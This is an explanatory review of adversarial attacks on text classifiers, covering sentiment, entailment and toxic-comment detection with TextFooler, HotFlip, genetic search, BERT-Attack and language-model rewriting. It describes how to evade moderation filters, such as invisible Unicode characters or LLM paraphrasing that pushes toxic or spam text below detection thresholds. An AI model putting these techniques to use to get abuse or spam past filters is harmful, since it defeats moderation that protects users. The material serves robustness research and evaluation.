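# Adversarial robustness of text classifiers: sentiment analysis, textual entailment and toxic-content detection

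## What does it mean for a text classifier to be robust to adversarial text?

A text classifier is a model that assigns a piece of text one label from a short, fixed list. Websites use such models to sort reviews, filter spam and flag abusive comments. Adversarial text is text that someone has deliberately altered so that the classifier mislabels it, though a human reader would still label it correctly. A classifier is robust to the extent that such alterations fail. Researchers adopted the question from image recognition and have studied it mostly on sentiment analysis, textual entailment and toxic-content detection.

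### Three tasks and their labels

In sentiment analysis, the classifier labels a text, often a film review, as positive or negative. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) uses the negative review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as its opening example.

Textual entailment involves two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The right label is entailment if the premise implies the hypothesis, contradiction if it rules the hypothesis out, and neutral if it does neither. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) pairs the premise "Oh, what a fool I feel!" with the hypothesis "I am beyond proud", a contradiction. If the hypothesis were "I feel foolish", the label would be entailment, and if it were "I missed my train", the label would be neutral.

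A toxicity detector scores comments for abuse. For example, "You are a coward and a fool" is toxic, while "I disagree with you" is not. The usual definition comes from Perspective API, a free scoring service that the Google subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 and, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, will run only until December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave a ...". The category list in Google Cloud's *Moderate text*, a newer service, keeps the rudeness but drops the part about leaving. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that even Perspective's annotators could call a comment toxic just for being rude or just for being likely to make someone leave. The correct label of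 a comment is therefore often less settled than that of a film review, which matters wherever the discussion below depends on a correct label.

The model computes a score for each label, usually between 0 and 1, and a decision rule turns the scores into a label. In sentiment analysis and entailment, the rule is to take the label with the highest score. For example, the model that Boucher and colleagues tested gave the fool-and-proud pair 99.8% for contradiction, so it labelled the pair a contradiction. With a toxicity detector, whoever runs the website sets a threshold above which the site acts on a comment. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a documentation page for the commenting system Talk, describes a default threshold of 0.8 on Perspective's score. If a comment exceeds it, the commenter gets a warning and a chance to rewrite. If the new version still exceeds it, the comment goes to a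 moderator before anyone else sees it.

An attacker therefore only has to get the score below the threshold. Lowering a comment's score from 0.82 to 0.78 gets it published, while the larger drop from 0.97 to 0.85 does not. The threshold has no natural meaning. Moderators using Talk see a "Toxic Probability Score", but Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective's score does not correspond to prevalence, severity or agreement among annotators. Jigsaw normalised the score against a data set that, unlike any real comment section, was half toxic and half harmless.

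### A formal definition

Suppose a classifier F gives a text x its correct label y, so that F(x) = y. Let the allowed set C(x) be all the texts that the attacker may submit in place of x. An adversarial example is a text x′ in C(x) whose correct label is still y but for which F(x′) ≠ y. The classifier is robust at x if C(x) contains no adversarial examples.

Morris and colleagues changed "film" to "films" in the soundtrack review. That change alone switched the prediction of BERT, a pretrained language model that researchers fine-tune for classification, from negative to positive.

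Robustness is a worst-case notion. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) expresses it as the largest change in output that any member of C(x) can cause. For a classifier, the change is 1 if the label differs and 0 if it does not, so one variant of a review that flips the label counts as a failure even if ten thousand others leave it unchanged. Computing the worst case exactly is intractable for most practical models, so researchers search C(x) with an attack. A failed search does not rule out that an untried text would flip the label. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. The distinction matters in entailment, where there are two wrong labels, but not in tasks with only two labels in total.

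The requirement that y stay correct is hard to enforce. Replacing "riveting" with "dull" flips the prediction, as it should, because the correct label changes too. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) says that an attack loses its purpose if the "should-be" output also changes, yet few of the attacks it covers took this constraint into account. People can't check every candidate text during an automated search, so researchers use a measurable substitute for the label. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind the widely used TextFooler attack, requires that F(x′) ≠ F(x) and that the similarity score between the two texts stay above a minimum. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses a similar definition, with a limit on distance.

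The substitute can fail in two ways. First, if the model misclassified x, a changed prediction may be a correction, and with two labels it must be. Second, similar meaning is only a proxy for having the same label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English, for which replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Meaning can also change without changing the label, as when a review is edited to praise the photography instead of the acting but is still positive.

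### Why an image can change invisibly and a text cannot

An image consists of brightness values that an attacker can change almost continuously, so thousands of tiny changes can add up to a new label from the classifier while the picture looks the same. The smallest possible change to a text is one character, which a reader can see and which can reverse the meaning, as when "now worth seeing" becomes "not worth seeing". Researchers can define C(x) for images as every picture within a small numerical distance of the original and trust that the correct label stays the same, but they cannot rely on small distances in this way for text. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) still calls the definition of a valid allowed set "a great challenge", and covers only character edits because meaning is so hard to preserve.

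An exception arises from how computers store text. Different character codes can look identical on a screen, as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" do, and some codes display nothing at all. Boucher and colleagues inserted codes with no visible effect into the two examples above. The score for "You are a coward and a fool" fell from 96.8% toxic to 8.2%, and the entailment pair went from 99.8% contradiction to 0.3%, though a reader would see the original sentences. These changes exploit the difference between the stored string and the displayed one. If an attack has to change the wording itself, somebody must decide which visible changes count as fair.

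### What the attacker has to preserve

Morris and colleagues sort the possible answers into four kinds of constraint. They illustrate each with a change to "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates it.

| Constraint | What it requires | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The text still means the same | "a winter's day" |
| Grammar | The change adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee" |
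| Overlap | Few characters differ from the original | Heavy misspelling throughout, as in "5umm3r's" |
| Non-suspicion | The text does not look altered | "Am I gonna compare thee" |

"Gonna" keeps the meaning and is grammatical enough, but it was first recorded in 1806, and a reader who knows the sonnet would suspect that the text had been changed.

Which of these an attacker needs depends on who will read the text. Someone who submits a plagiarised paper must get past both a plagiarism checker and a teacher, so the text must stay grammatical. People who read an illegally distributed PDF know that someone has altered it and don't mind, as long as the content is intact. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) describe the same collusion between a pirate who streams a boxing match and its viewers in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, whose taxonomy Morris and colleagues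 built on. They also looked for a real system whose attacker would strictly need an indistinguishable change, and found none.

Abuse is similar. Someone who writes an insult wants the target to understand it and has little reason to worry about grammar or looking natural, at least until human moderators get involved. Overlap with an original text matters even less. The "content troll" that Gilmer and colleagues describe wants to get any objectionable material onto a platform and can write it from scratch, in which case there is no original x to measure a distance from. Gilmer and colleagues therefore prefer a wider definition, under which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. This is closer to what a moderation team faces, though the narrower definition suits experiments because the correct label is known in advance.

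For sentiment analysis and textual entailment, it is harder to identify anyone who would gain much from swapping a synonym. Most of that work makes better sense as diagnosis, a way to find out which words a model relies on. For this purpose, the requirement that edits preserve meaning matters most, since a model that changes its label when the meaning changes may be right.

### What the attacker can see

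An attacker with white-box access can read the model's parameters and compute gradients, which show how strongly each part of the input affects the scores. A black-box attacker can only submit texts and see the output, which may be a set of scores or just a label. The difference is large because scores show when an edit has helped a little, while a label shows nothing until the prediction flips. TextFooler needs scores. Jin and colleagues report that it used 1,134 queries against BERT on film reviews averaging 215 words, so a service with a low cap on queries would be a much harder target. Schwinn and colleagues also list a "no-box" attacker, who has no direct access to the model and has to prepare texts elsewhere and hope that they work.

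Perspective returns scores to users whom Jigsaw has approved. A commenter on a site that runs Talk sees only a warning, so they effectively have label-only access and very few queries, unless they can also test text on Perspective directly.

Researchers who test defences usually give the attacker white-box access, on the principle that security should not depend on keeping the design secret. The extra access can only help, since the attacker is free to ignore it. So when a paper reports more robustness against a white-box attack than against a black-box one, Gilmer and colleagues take it as a sign that the white-box attack's search got stuck and the evaluation is incomplete.

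### Counting successes

Suppose a tester takes 1,000 reviews with known labels. The classifier labels 900 of them correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. The attack then goes to work on those 900 and flips 765. Its success rate is 765/900, or 85%. That leaves 135 reviews with the right label, and after-attack accuracy is 135/1,000, or 13.5%. The measures are linked:

after-attack accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate) = 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.135

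These figures are close to a real result. When Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on 1,000 film reviews from IMDB, the attack replaced 6.1% of the words and reduced BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%, a success rate of 85.0%.

The same experiment can give different percentages depending on which reviews are counted. Dividing the 765 flips by all 1,000 reviews gives 76.5%, and adding the 100 original mistakes to the flips gives 86.5%. After-attack accuracy is too high if the search missed altered texts that would have fooled the classifier, and too low if some of the altered texts no longer deserve their original label.

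Differences in constraints distort comparisons far more. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had reported for an earlier attack, GeneticAttack, but TextFooler also allowed replacement words to differ more from the originals. When Morris and colleagues reran both search methods under identical constraints, on 1,000 film reviews against BERT, GeneticAttack's search succeeded more often, though it used more than 40 times as many queries. Under TextFooler's loose constraints, GeneticAttack's search succeeded on 95.0% of reviews and TextFooler's on 91.1%; under strict constraints, the figures were 12.0% and 10.6%. Changing the search method moved the success rate by at most four points, while changing the constraints moved it by at least eighty. Only human readers can settle how strict the constraints should be.

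Comparing two attack success rates supports a conclusion only if both estimate the same quantity and each measures it validly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make this argument about attacks on systems that generate text in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, and it also applies to text classifiers. Comparing rates that estimate different quantities is like comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

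Recent papers still differ considerably in the attacks they use to test robustness. GAversary, the attack in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), makes somewhat larger changes to film reviews to reduce accuracy further, and the paper recommends it where fidelity to the original matters less. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) instead applies a predefined set of surface changes with no automated search. Withstanding a fixed list of changes is much easier than withstanding an attacker who fits every edit to the classifier's scores. The classifier itself can also change between tests. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers, and Hartmann and colleagues cite a rescoring of one well-known set of prompts in which 49% fewer were labelled toxic. Two attacks on "Perspective" from different years may therefore have faced different models.

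### Ordinary errors on unfamiliar data

Classifiers also fail when nobody is trying to fool them. In a study that Hartmann and colleagues cite, researchers compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgements of incivility. The best F1 score at any threshold was 0.33. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect classifier scores 1. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the model rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. The model handled this ordinary language badly either because the language differed from its training data or because it had learned to associate the wrong words with abuse.

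Such failures concern the average text from some source, and one can measure them by sampling from it. Adversarial robustness concerns the worst text in C(x), and sampling reveals little about it. A model can do well on average and terribly in the worst case. BERT's accuracy on IMDB, for example, was 90.9% on the original text and 13.6% under attack.

In practice the two kinds of failure overlap. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses hate speech that is implicit and relies on background knowledge, so a troll who writes that way does not need to alter the text to evade it. Under the narrow definition, the comment is not an adversarial example, because the detector never labelled it correctly in the first place. Under the definition that Gilmer and colleagues prefer, it is one if somebody chose the wording to get past the filter.

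## How do attacks find a text that changes the label?

An attack on a text classifier searches through altered versions of a text for one that the classifier mislabels. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) divides any such search into four parts, and the library of the same name rebuilds 16 published attacks from them. The goal function checks whether the attack has succeeded, usually by testing whether the label is now wrong. The transformation generates changes, such as swapping a word for a synonym. The constraints exclude changes that stray too far from the original, and the search method determines which of the remaining ones to test and in what order. The transformation and the constraints together define the allowed set C(x) in the formal definition.

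In one example, TextFooler changes "Perfect performance by the actor" to "Spotless performance by the actor", and a BERT classifier goes from 99% positive to 100% negative. Such a swap is easy to find in a five-word text, but the number of possible changes grows rapidly with length. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) count (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions of a text with W words and T possible replacements for each. With ten replacements for each of 20 words, that is about 7 × 10^20 versions. Attackers therefore test only a small fraction of them, and published attacks differ mainly in how they choose which versions to test and how they generate replacement words.

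### TextFooler, step by step

TextFooler first finds out which words the prediction depends on most and then replaces them in that order.

To rank the words, it deletes each one in turn and records how the scores change. Let F_Y(X) be the score that the classifier gives to the correct label Y on the text X, and let X∖w be the text without the word w. The importance of w is

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w), if the label is still Y after the deletion;

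I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)], if the label changes from Y to some other label Z.

Suppose a sentiment classifier scores the sentence "a slow but moving film" 0.90 positive and 0.10 negative. (All the scores in this example are invented.) Deleting "moving" changes the scores to 0.40 positive and 0.60 negative. This flips the label, so the longer formula applies, and the importance of "moving" is (0.90 − 0.40) + (0.60 − 0.10) = 1.00. Deleting "film" lowers the positive score to 0.88, an importance of 0.02. Deleting "slow" raises it to 0.95, an importance of −0.05. TextFooler skips "a" and "but" because they are stop words, very common words whose replacement tends to make the sentence ungrammatical. It therefore attacks "moving" first, then "film", then "slow".

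With two labels, the extra term never changes this order, because a word whose deletion flips the label always lowers the correct score more than a word whose deletion doesn't. With three labels, it can. Suppose a pair of sentences scores 0.50 for entailment, the correct label, 0.30 for neutral and 0.20 for contradiction. If deleting "red" changes the scores to 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, the label stays the same and the importance of "red" is 0.14. If deleting "running" changes them to 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10, the entailment score drops by only 0.10, but the label becomes neutral and the extra term adds 0.20. "Running" therefore has an importance of 0.30 and ranks above "red", which makes sense because deleting it is enough to change the label.

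Next, TextFooler looks for replacements for the top word using word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that related words lie close together. Jin and colleagues chose embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to place synonyms near each other, and took up to 50 neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Suppose the neighbours of "moving" are "touching", "stirring", "affecting", "shifting" and "motion".

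Two filters then remove some of the candidates. The part-of-speech filter removes "motion" because it is a noun and the sentence needs an adjective. For the similarity filter, TextFooler puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and compares the result with the original using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. "A slow but shifting film" uses the wrong sense of "moving", so suppose its similarity score falls below the minimum.

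That leaves three candidates for the classifier to score:

| Altered sentence | Positive score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| a slow but touching film | 0.81 | positive |
| a slow but stirring film | 0.63 | positive |
| a slow but affecting film | 0.46 | negative |

"Affecting" flips the label, so the attack stops and returns "a slow but affecting film". If several candidates had flipped it, TextFooler would have returned the one most similar to the original sentence. If none had, it would have kept the candidate with the lowest positive score and moved on to "film". This search is greedy, meaning that it takes the best option at each step and never revises an earlier choice. The attack uses nine queries: one for the original sentence, five for the deletions and three for the candidates.

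The similarity filter helps exclude replacements that don't preserve the meaning. In the review sentence "their computer animated faces are very expressive", TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "affective" when the filter was on and with "diction" when it was off. ("Diction" is a noun, so the part-of-speech filter evidently lets some errors through.) Jin and colleagues describe the filter as comparing each candidate with the source text, but their pseudocode compares it with the latest altered version. If the filter works as in the pseudocode, a text could drift far from the original through a series of small changes that each pass.

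### TextFooler's results on BERT

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts from each of several data sets. MR contains single sentences from film reviews, while IMDB contains full reviews. SNLI's entailment pairs are based on image captions, and MultiNLI's come from a wider range of sources, including speech, fiction and government reports. BERT dates from 2018, so the results are for classifiers of that generation.

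| Data set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Average length in words | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film reviews) | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 20 | 166 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 215 | 1,134 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 152 | 827 |
| AG (news topics) | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 43 | 357 |
| Fake news | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 885 | 4,403 |
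| SNLI (entailment) | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 8 | 60 |
| MultiNLI (entailment) | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 11 | 78 |

These numbers count every altered text that passed the automatic filters, whether or not a human reader would still give it the original label.

TextFooler changed 6.1% of the words on IMDB, or about 13 of 215. On SNLI, it altered the hypothesis, changing one or two of its eight words (18.5%). This reduced BERT's accuracy to 4.0%, far below the 33% that random guessing among three labels would achieve. When Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, reran TextFooler on the SNLI premises instead, BERT kept 20.8% accuracy even though the attack changed a third of the words.

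Older classifiers did worse. The accuracy of a convolutional network, which reads a text through a sliding window a few words wide, fell from 89.2% to 0.0% on IMDB with only 3.5% of the words changed. On fake news, Jin and colleagues found it easy to turn a real article into one that the classifier called fake and much harder to do the reverse. Average success rates can hide this difference, which matters because a person spreading fake news only cares about the harder direction.

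### How much does the ranking matter?

To test the ranking step, Jin and colleagues replaced words in random order while changing the same share of words. BERT's accuracy on MR after the attack was 68.3%, compared with 11.5% with the ranking. On AG it was 80.8% rather than 12.5%, and on SNLI 59.2% rather than 4.0%. They conclude that the attack is ineffective without the ranking.

Yoo and colleagues got a very different result. They also compared random order with ranking by deletion, but they let the search continue through the whole text. On MR, with BERT as the target and strict constraints, random order succeeded on 17.6% of the texts and ranking on 17.0%. On Yelp reviews, with a source that offered more synonyms, random order succeeded on 72.3% and ranking on 91.9%.

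The cap on the number of changes probably explains most of the disagreement. An attack that may change only three words has to pick the important ones, but one that may go through all 20 will reach them eventually. Ranking therefore mainly reduces the number of changes, and it raises the success rate when few changes are allowed. Li and colleagues' experiment on MultiNLI fits this explanation. When their attack started from the most important words, it left BERT with 7.9% accuracy and changed 8.8% of the words. In random order it left 20.2% and changed 12.2%, and when it started from the least important words it left 27.2% and changed 15.0%.

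### Swaps guided by the gradient

TextFooler deletes words and tests candidate replacements because it has no access to the classifier's internals. An attacker with white-box access can estimate the effect of every possible swap at once. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) does this using the gradient of the loss J, a number that grows as the classifier assigns less probability to the correct label.

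HotFlip represents each character or word by a one-hot vector, a list with one place for every item in the vocabulary, a 1 in the place of the item that is present and 0 everywhere else. Swapping item a for item b subtracts 1 from a's place and adds 1 to b's. To a first approximation, the loss therefore changes by

∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a.

A word-based classifier turns the one-hot vector into an embedding before doing anything else. If e_a and e_b are the embeddings of the two words and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position, the chain rule gives ∂J/∂x_b = e_b · g and likewise for a. The estimate becomes

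change in J ≈ (e_b − e_a) · g,

which is the difference between the embeddings multiplied by the gradient. It is large when the new word lies in the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. Let "moving" be (0.8, 0.2), "touching" (0.7, 0.2) and "affecting" (0.5, 0.6), and let g be (−1.0, 1.5). Replacing "moving" with "touching" gives an estimate of (−0.1)(−1.0) + (0)(1.5) = 0.1. Replacing it with "affecting" gives (−0.3)(−1.0) + (0.4)(1.5) = 0.9. HotFlip would choose "affecting" without running the classifier on either new sentence.

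A text of L characters with an alphabet of V symbols allows roughly L × V single-character swaps, and an attacker who works by trial and error has to run the classifier on each. HotFlip estimates the effect of all of them from one forward pass, which computes the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. The estimate is a straight-line extrapolation, so it is accurate for tiny changes but may be inaccurate for a larger change such as swapping a word. HotFlip therefore recomputes the gradient after each change. It also uses beam search, which keeps several of the best partly altered texts at every step, while a greedy search keeps only one.

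Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked a classifier that reads news articles character by character. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a sentence about the centenary of Soweto changed the predicted topic from World (57% confidence) to Science and Technology (95%). The attack used beam search with a width of ten and could change at most 10% of the characters. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the articles, even when the wrong label needed a confidence of 0.9 to count as a success.

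For word swaps, Ebrahimi and colleagues required the replacement to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original word and the same part of speech, and they excluded stop words and other forms of the same word. With these constraints, they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the film-review sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. One changed the label from negative to positive by replacing "good" with "terrific" in a review that called "enigma" a good name for a movie. The low yield reflects the constraints more than the gradient. TextFooler, for comparison, allows looser synonyms and any number of swaps.

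HotFlip also has to run a new search for every text. *White-to-Black* (2019), which trains a separate attack model on HotFlip's output, describes this as one of HotFlip's main drawbacks. Later researchers used the same gradient score to find phrases that mislead a classifier on almost any input.

Knowing the gradient often doesn't improve the ranking of words. Yoo and colleagues compared ranking by gradient with ranking by deleting or blanking out words, and the black-box rankings did at least as well in 12 of 15 settings. Ranking by gradient did take fewer queries. On Yelp reviews with strictly limited synonyms, the gradient-ranked attack took 55 queries per success, while the deletion-ranked attack took 189.

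### Genetic search

A greedy attack can miss a successful combination of replacements because it settles on one replacement before trying the next. In the toy example, if no replacement for "moving" had flipped the label, TextFooler would have kept "stirring", even if "touching" would have combined better with a later change to "film". Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) tried to avoid this in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* by working on many altered versions of the text at once.

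One attack starts by making 60 copies of the text and changing one word in each. It picks the word at random, favouring words with many synonyms, and finds its eight nearest neighbours in an embedding space. It uses a language model to select the four that best fit the surrounding words, then chooses the one that most raises the score of the wrong label. To create the next generation, the attack combines pairs of copies, and those with higher scores for the wrong label are more likely to become parents. Each child takes every word from one parent or the other at random, then gets one further change. If one parent has "sluggish" for "slow" and the other has "stirring" for "moving", a child can inherit both. The best copy always passes to the next generation unchanged. The attack runs for at most 20 generations.

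Against an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, the attack succeeded on 97% of IMDB reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy version that used the same word changes without the breeding succeeded on 52% and changed 19%. On SNLI, where the attack had to turn entailment into contradiction or the reverse, it succeeded 70% of the time. In one success, replacing "runner" with "racer" in the hypothesis "A runner wants to head for the finish line" took the classifier from 86% entailment to 43% contradiction.

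The comparison with the greedy version is less impressive than it looks, because that version picked its words at random and had no ranking. Yoo and colleagues held the allowed changes fixed and compared the search methods directly. These are their results for BERT on Yelp reviews, with synonyms from the lexical database WordNet:

| Search method | Success rate | Queries per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
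| Greedy, words in random order | 53.9% | 118 |
| Greedy, words ranked by deletion (as in TextFooler) | 54.3% | 238 |
| Greedy, all words tried at every step | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Genetic | 62.1% | 8,257 |
| Beam search, eight versions kept | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 |

Particle swarm optimisation, like genetic search, works on a population of candidate texts, but it pulls each one towards the best found so far. It is the most successful method here and uses by far the most queries. Genetic search does slightly worse than a plain greedy search that uses less than a fifth of the queries. Across 15 settings, Yoo and colleagues found that genetic search beat the wider beam search only once, although it used more queries in 11. This is compatible with the earlier finding that genetic search succeeds somewhat more often than TextFooler's search under identical constraints,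 since TextFooler's search is among those on the list that use the fewest queries.

The choice of search method matters more for longer texts, because the computation needed for a ranked greedy search grows in proportion to the number of words, while for beam search it grows with the square of that number. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of one or two sentences and ranked greedy search for anything much longer, especially for someone who needs many altered texts to retrain a model. Half of the 16 attacks in TextAttack use some form of ranked greedy search.

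### Replacement words from a language model

TextFooler uses the same list of synonyms for a word whatever sentence the word appears in. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "The restaurant service was poor", where a synonym list may offer "broke" for "poor". A masked language model learns to fill in blanks from the words on both sides, so it can suggest replacements that fit the sentence. BERT is a masked language model before fine-tuning, and two attacks published in April 2020 use it against its own fine-tuned versions.

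BAE hides an important word, uses BERT to predict the 50 most likely replacements, and tests those that pass part-of-speech and sentence-similarity filters. It can also insert a new word next to an important one. Such insertions changed "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises", which the classifier labelled negative.

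However, a word can fit the sentence and still change its meaning. For "the food was good", a masked language model will readily suggest "bad" in place of "good". Garg and Ramakrishnan rely on the similarity filter to catch such cases. Li and colleagues try to prevent them in their attack, BERT-Attack, by leaving the original word visible. If "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well. If BERT is given the whole sentence, its suggestions for that position stay closer to "cat". One pass over the text then yields candidates for every position, so BERT-Attack doesn't need to run the language model again after each change. For sentiment analysis, it also uses a dictionary to remove known antonyms.

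On IMDB, BERT-Attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 11.4%, compared with 13.6% for TextFooler. The difference in accuracy is small, but BERT-Attack changed 4.4% of the words rather than 6.1% and used 454 queries rather than 1,134. In one review, replacing "highly" with "inordinately" in "i highly recommend it" was enough to change the label. On the short hypotheses of SNLI, TextFooler reduced accuracy further than BERT-Attack, to 4.0% rather than 7.4%, but used almost four times as many queries. Li and colleagues suspect that BERT-Attack's contextual replacement works less well when there is hardly any context.

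BAE's results also depend on which edits it can make, as well as on where its words come from. When Garg and Ramakrishnan attacked BERT on MR, TextFooler reduced accuracy to 30.7%. BAE was weaker when it only replaced words, leaving 44.1%. It left 32.1% when it only inserted words, and 19.2% when it replaced words and then inserted others. Most of BAE's advantage over TextFooler on this classifier therefore comes from being allowed to add words, which gives it a larger allowed set.

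TextFooler's figure in that experiment is 30.7%, while Jin and colleagues reported 11.5% for the same attack on the same data set and type of model. A stricter similarity threshold or a differently trained BERT could produce this gap, which is larger than most of the differences these papers report between attacks.

### Do altered texts fool other models?

A no-box attack works only if texts made to fool one classifier also fool another. Jin and colleagues tested this by giving two models the texts that had fooled a third. The two models still labelled 74.9% to 90.2% of the texts correctly on IMDB and 49.4% to 67.7% on SNLI. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with BERT-Attack, where other models correctly labelled 71% to 87% of the texts on IMDB and 43% to 60% on MultiNLI.

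Attacks therefore transfer poorly between classifiers on long reviews and fairly well on entailment. One plausible reason is that an IMDB attack tailors a dozen word changes to one classifier and stops as soon as the label changes, so another classifier with slightly different scores may not be fooled. Changing one word in an eight-word hypothesis leaves less room to tailor the attack. Some of those changes may also change the correct label, in which case every good model would change its answer and be counted as wrong.

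Jin and colleagues also claim that texts made against BERT, the most accurate model, transfer best, but their figures don't clearly support this. In four cases, texts made against BERT and texts made against another model were tested on the same third model. The BERT texts lowered the third model's accuracy clearly more in one case, clearly less in two, and about the same in the fourth.

### Attacks since 2025

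Word-by-word search is still in use. GAversary, the attack in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, evolves a population of 60 candidate texts for up to 20 generations, the same settings that Alzantot and colleagues used in 2018. Its novelty is that it looks for replacement words that fit the four words on either side. In its best case, it reduced a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE reduced it to 27.6%. But GAversary changed nearly twice as many words as BAE, and it doesn't require replacements to match the original word's part of speech or meaning. Judging by the history of this field, the missing constraints may account for much of the gain.

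Other researchers use a language model to rewrite the text instead of drawing substitutes from a list of synonyms. *Adversarial Text Generation with Dynamic Contextual Perturbation* (2025) proposes revising a text repeatedly with its whole context in view, arguing that local word swaps often produce inconsistent or detectable results. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) uses language-model rewriting against classifiers that try to tell false statements from true ones, and points out that anyone with access to a chatbot can now ask for such a rewrite.

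The most detailed results come from *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, two large language models from 2024, both to classify texts and to generate the altered versions. The tasks were spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. They included no film reviews or entailment pairs, so the results can't be compared with TextFooler's. The stronger of the paper's attacks succeeded on 75% of toxic comments against GPT-4o and 86% against Llama. For SMS spam, the rates were 51.5% and 63.5%. An earlier attack used a language model to generate typos, synonyms and paraphrases without tailoring them to the text, and its success rate was about 1% or less in every case.

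The attacker in these experiments sees only the label, which would rule out TextFooler because it needs the classifier's scores. A language model can still produce a reasonable guess about why a message looks like spam without scores. Sultana and colleagues allowed at most eight rounds of feedback per text, at an average cost of seven cents on GPT-4o, whereas TextFooler needed 60 queries even for an eight-word hypothesis.

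The weak point in this set-up is the check on meaning, which is also done by a language model. A version of the attack that needs less computation appeared to do better than the main one on SMS spam against Llama, at 74.0%. Sultana and colleagues read the output and found that many of the altered messages were much shorter than the originals and kept only fragments of them, yet Llama had rated them as highly similar. Some of the apparent successes therefore no longer contained much of the spam.

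## Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

A flipped label is a classifier error only if the original label is still correct for the altered text. TextFooler flipped BERT's label on 85% of full-length film reviews, but automatic similarity scores, not readers, determined which changes it could make. Several groups have since asked people to read texts altered by TextFooler, and their estimates of the share that is valid range from about 4% to 93%. Much of that range comes from differences in the questions they asked.

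### Why sentiment is a hard case

TextFooler first replaces the words that most affect the prediction, and in a review those are usually the words that express the opinion. In an example from Morris and colleagues, it changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed its label from positive to negative, and a human reader might well do the same.

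They also printed ten randomly chosen attempts, nine of which flipped the label. In one, a "hardly memorable" film became "just memorable". In others, "beautifully articulated" portrayals became "terribly jointed" and a "powerful" story became "pompous". Some of the nine seem to keep their meaning, though. Replacing "passable" with "presentable" in "this could be a passable date film" changed BERT's prediction from 99.1% negative to 86.6% positive, but the sentence means much the same.

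An attack searches for edits that flip the classifier's label, and an easy way to do this with a good classifier is to change the sentiment of the text. Unless the filters are strict, successful edits will therefore preserve the original meaning less well than failed ones.

### Asking readers about meaning

Morris and colleagues collected altered texts from two attacks, TextFooler, which had fooled BERT, and GeneticAttack, which had fooled an older LSTM classifier. They sampled 100 texts for each combination of attack and data set. Ten crowd workers saw each original beside its altered version, with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers required an average of at least 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and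 GeneticAttack's 2.70.

A grammar checker also found that 50% of TextFooler's altered texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's had more errors than the originals. The errors included "a grates, lanky flick". Workers asked to judge whether a computer had altered a sentence were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

These ratings are noisy, since on average only about five of the ten workers chose the most popular answer for a pair. An average of 3.28 also doesn't determine what share of the texts is valid, because a mix of perfect and terrible texts could produce it.

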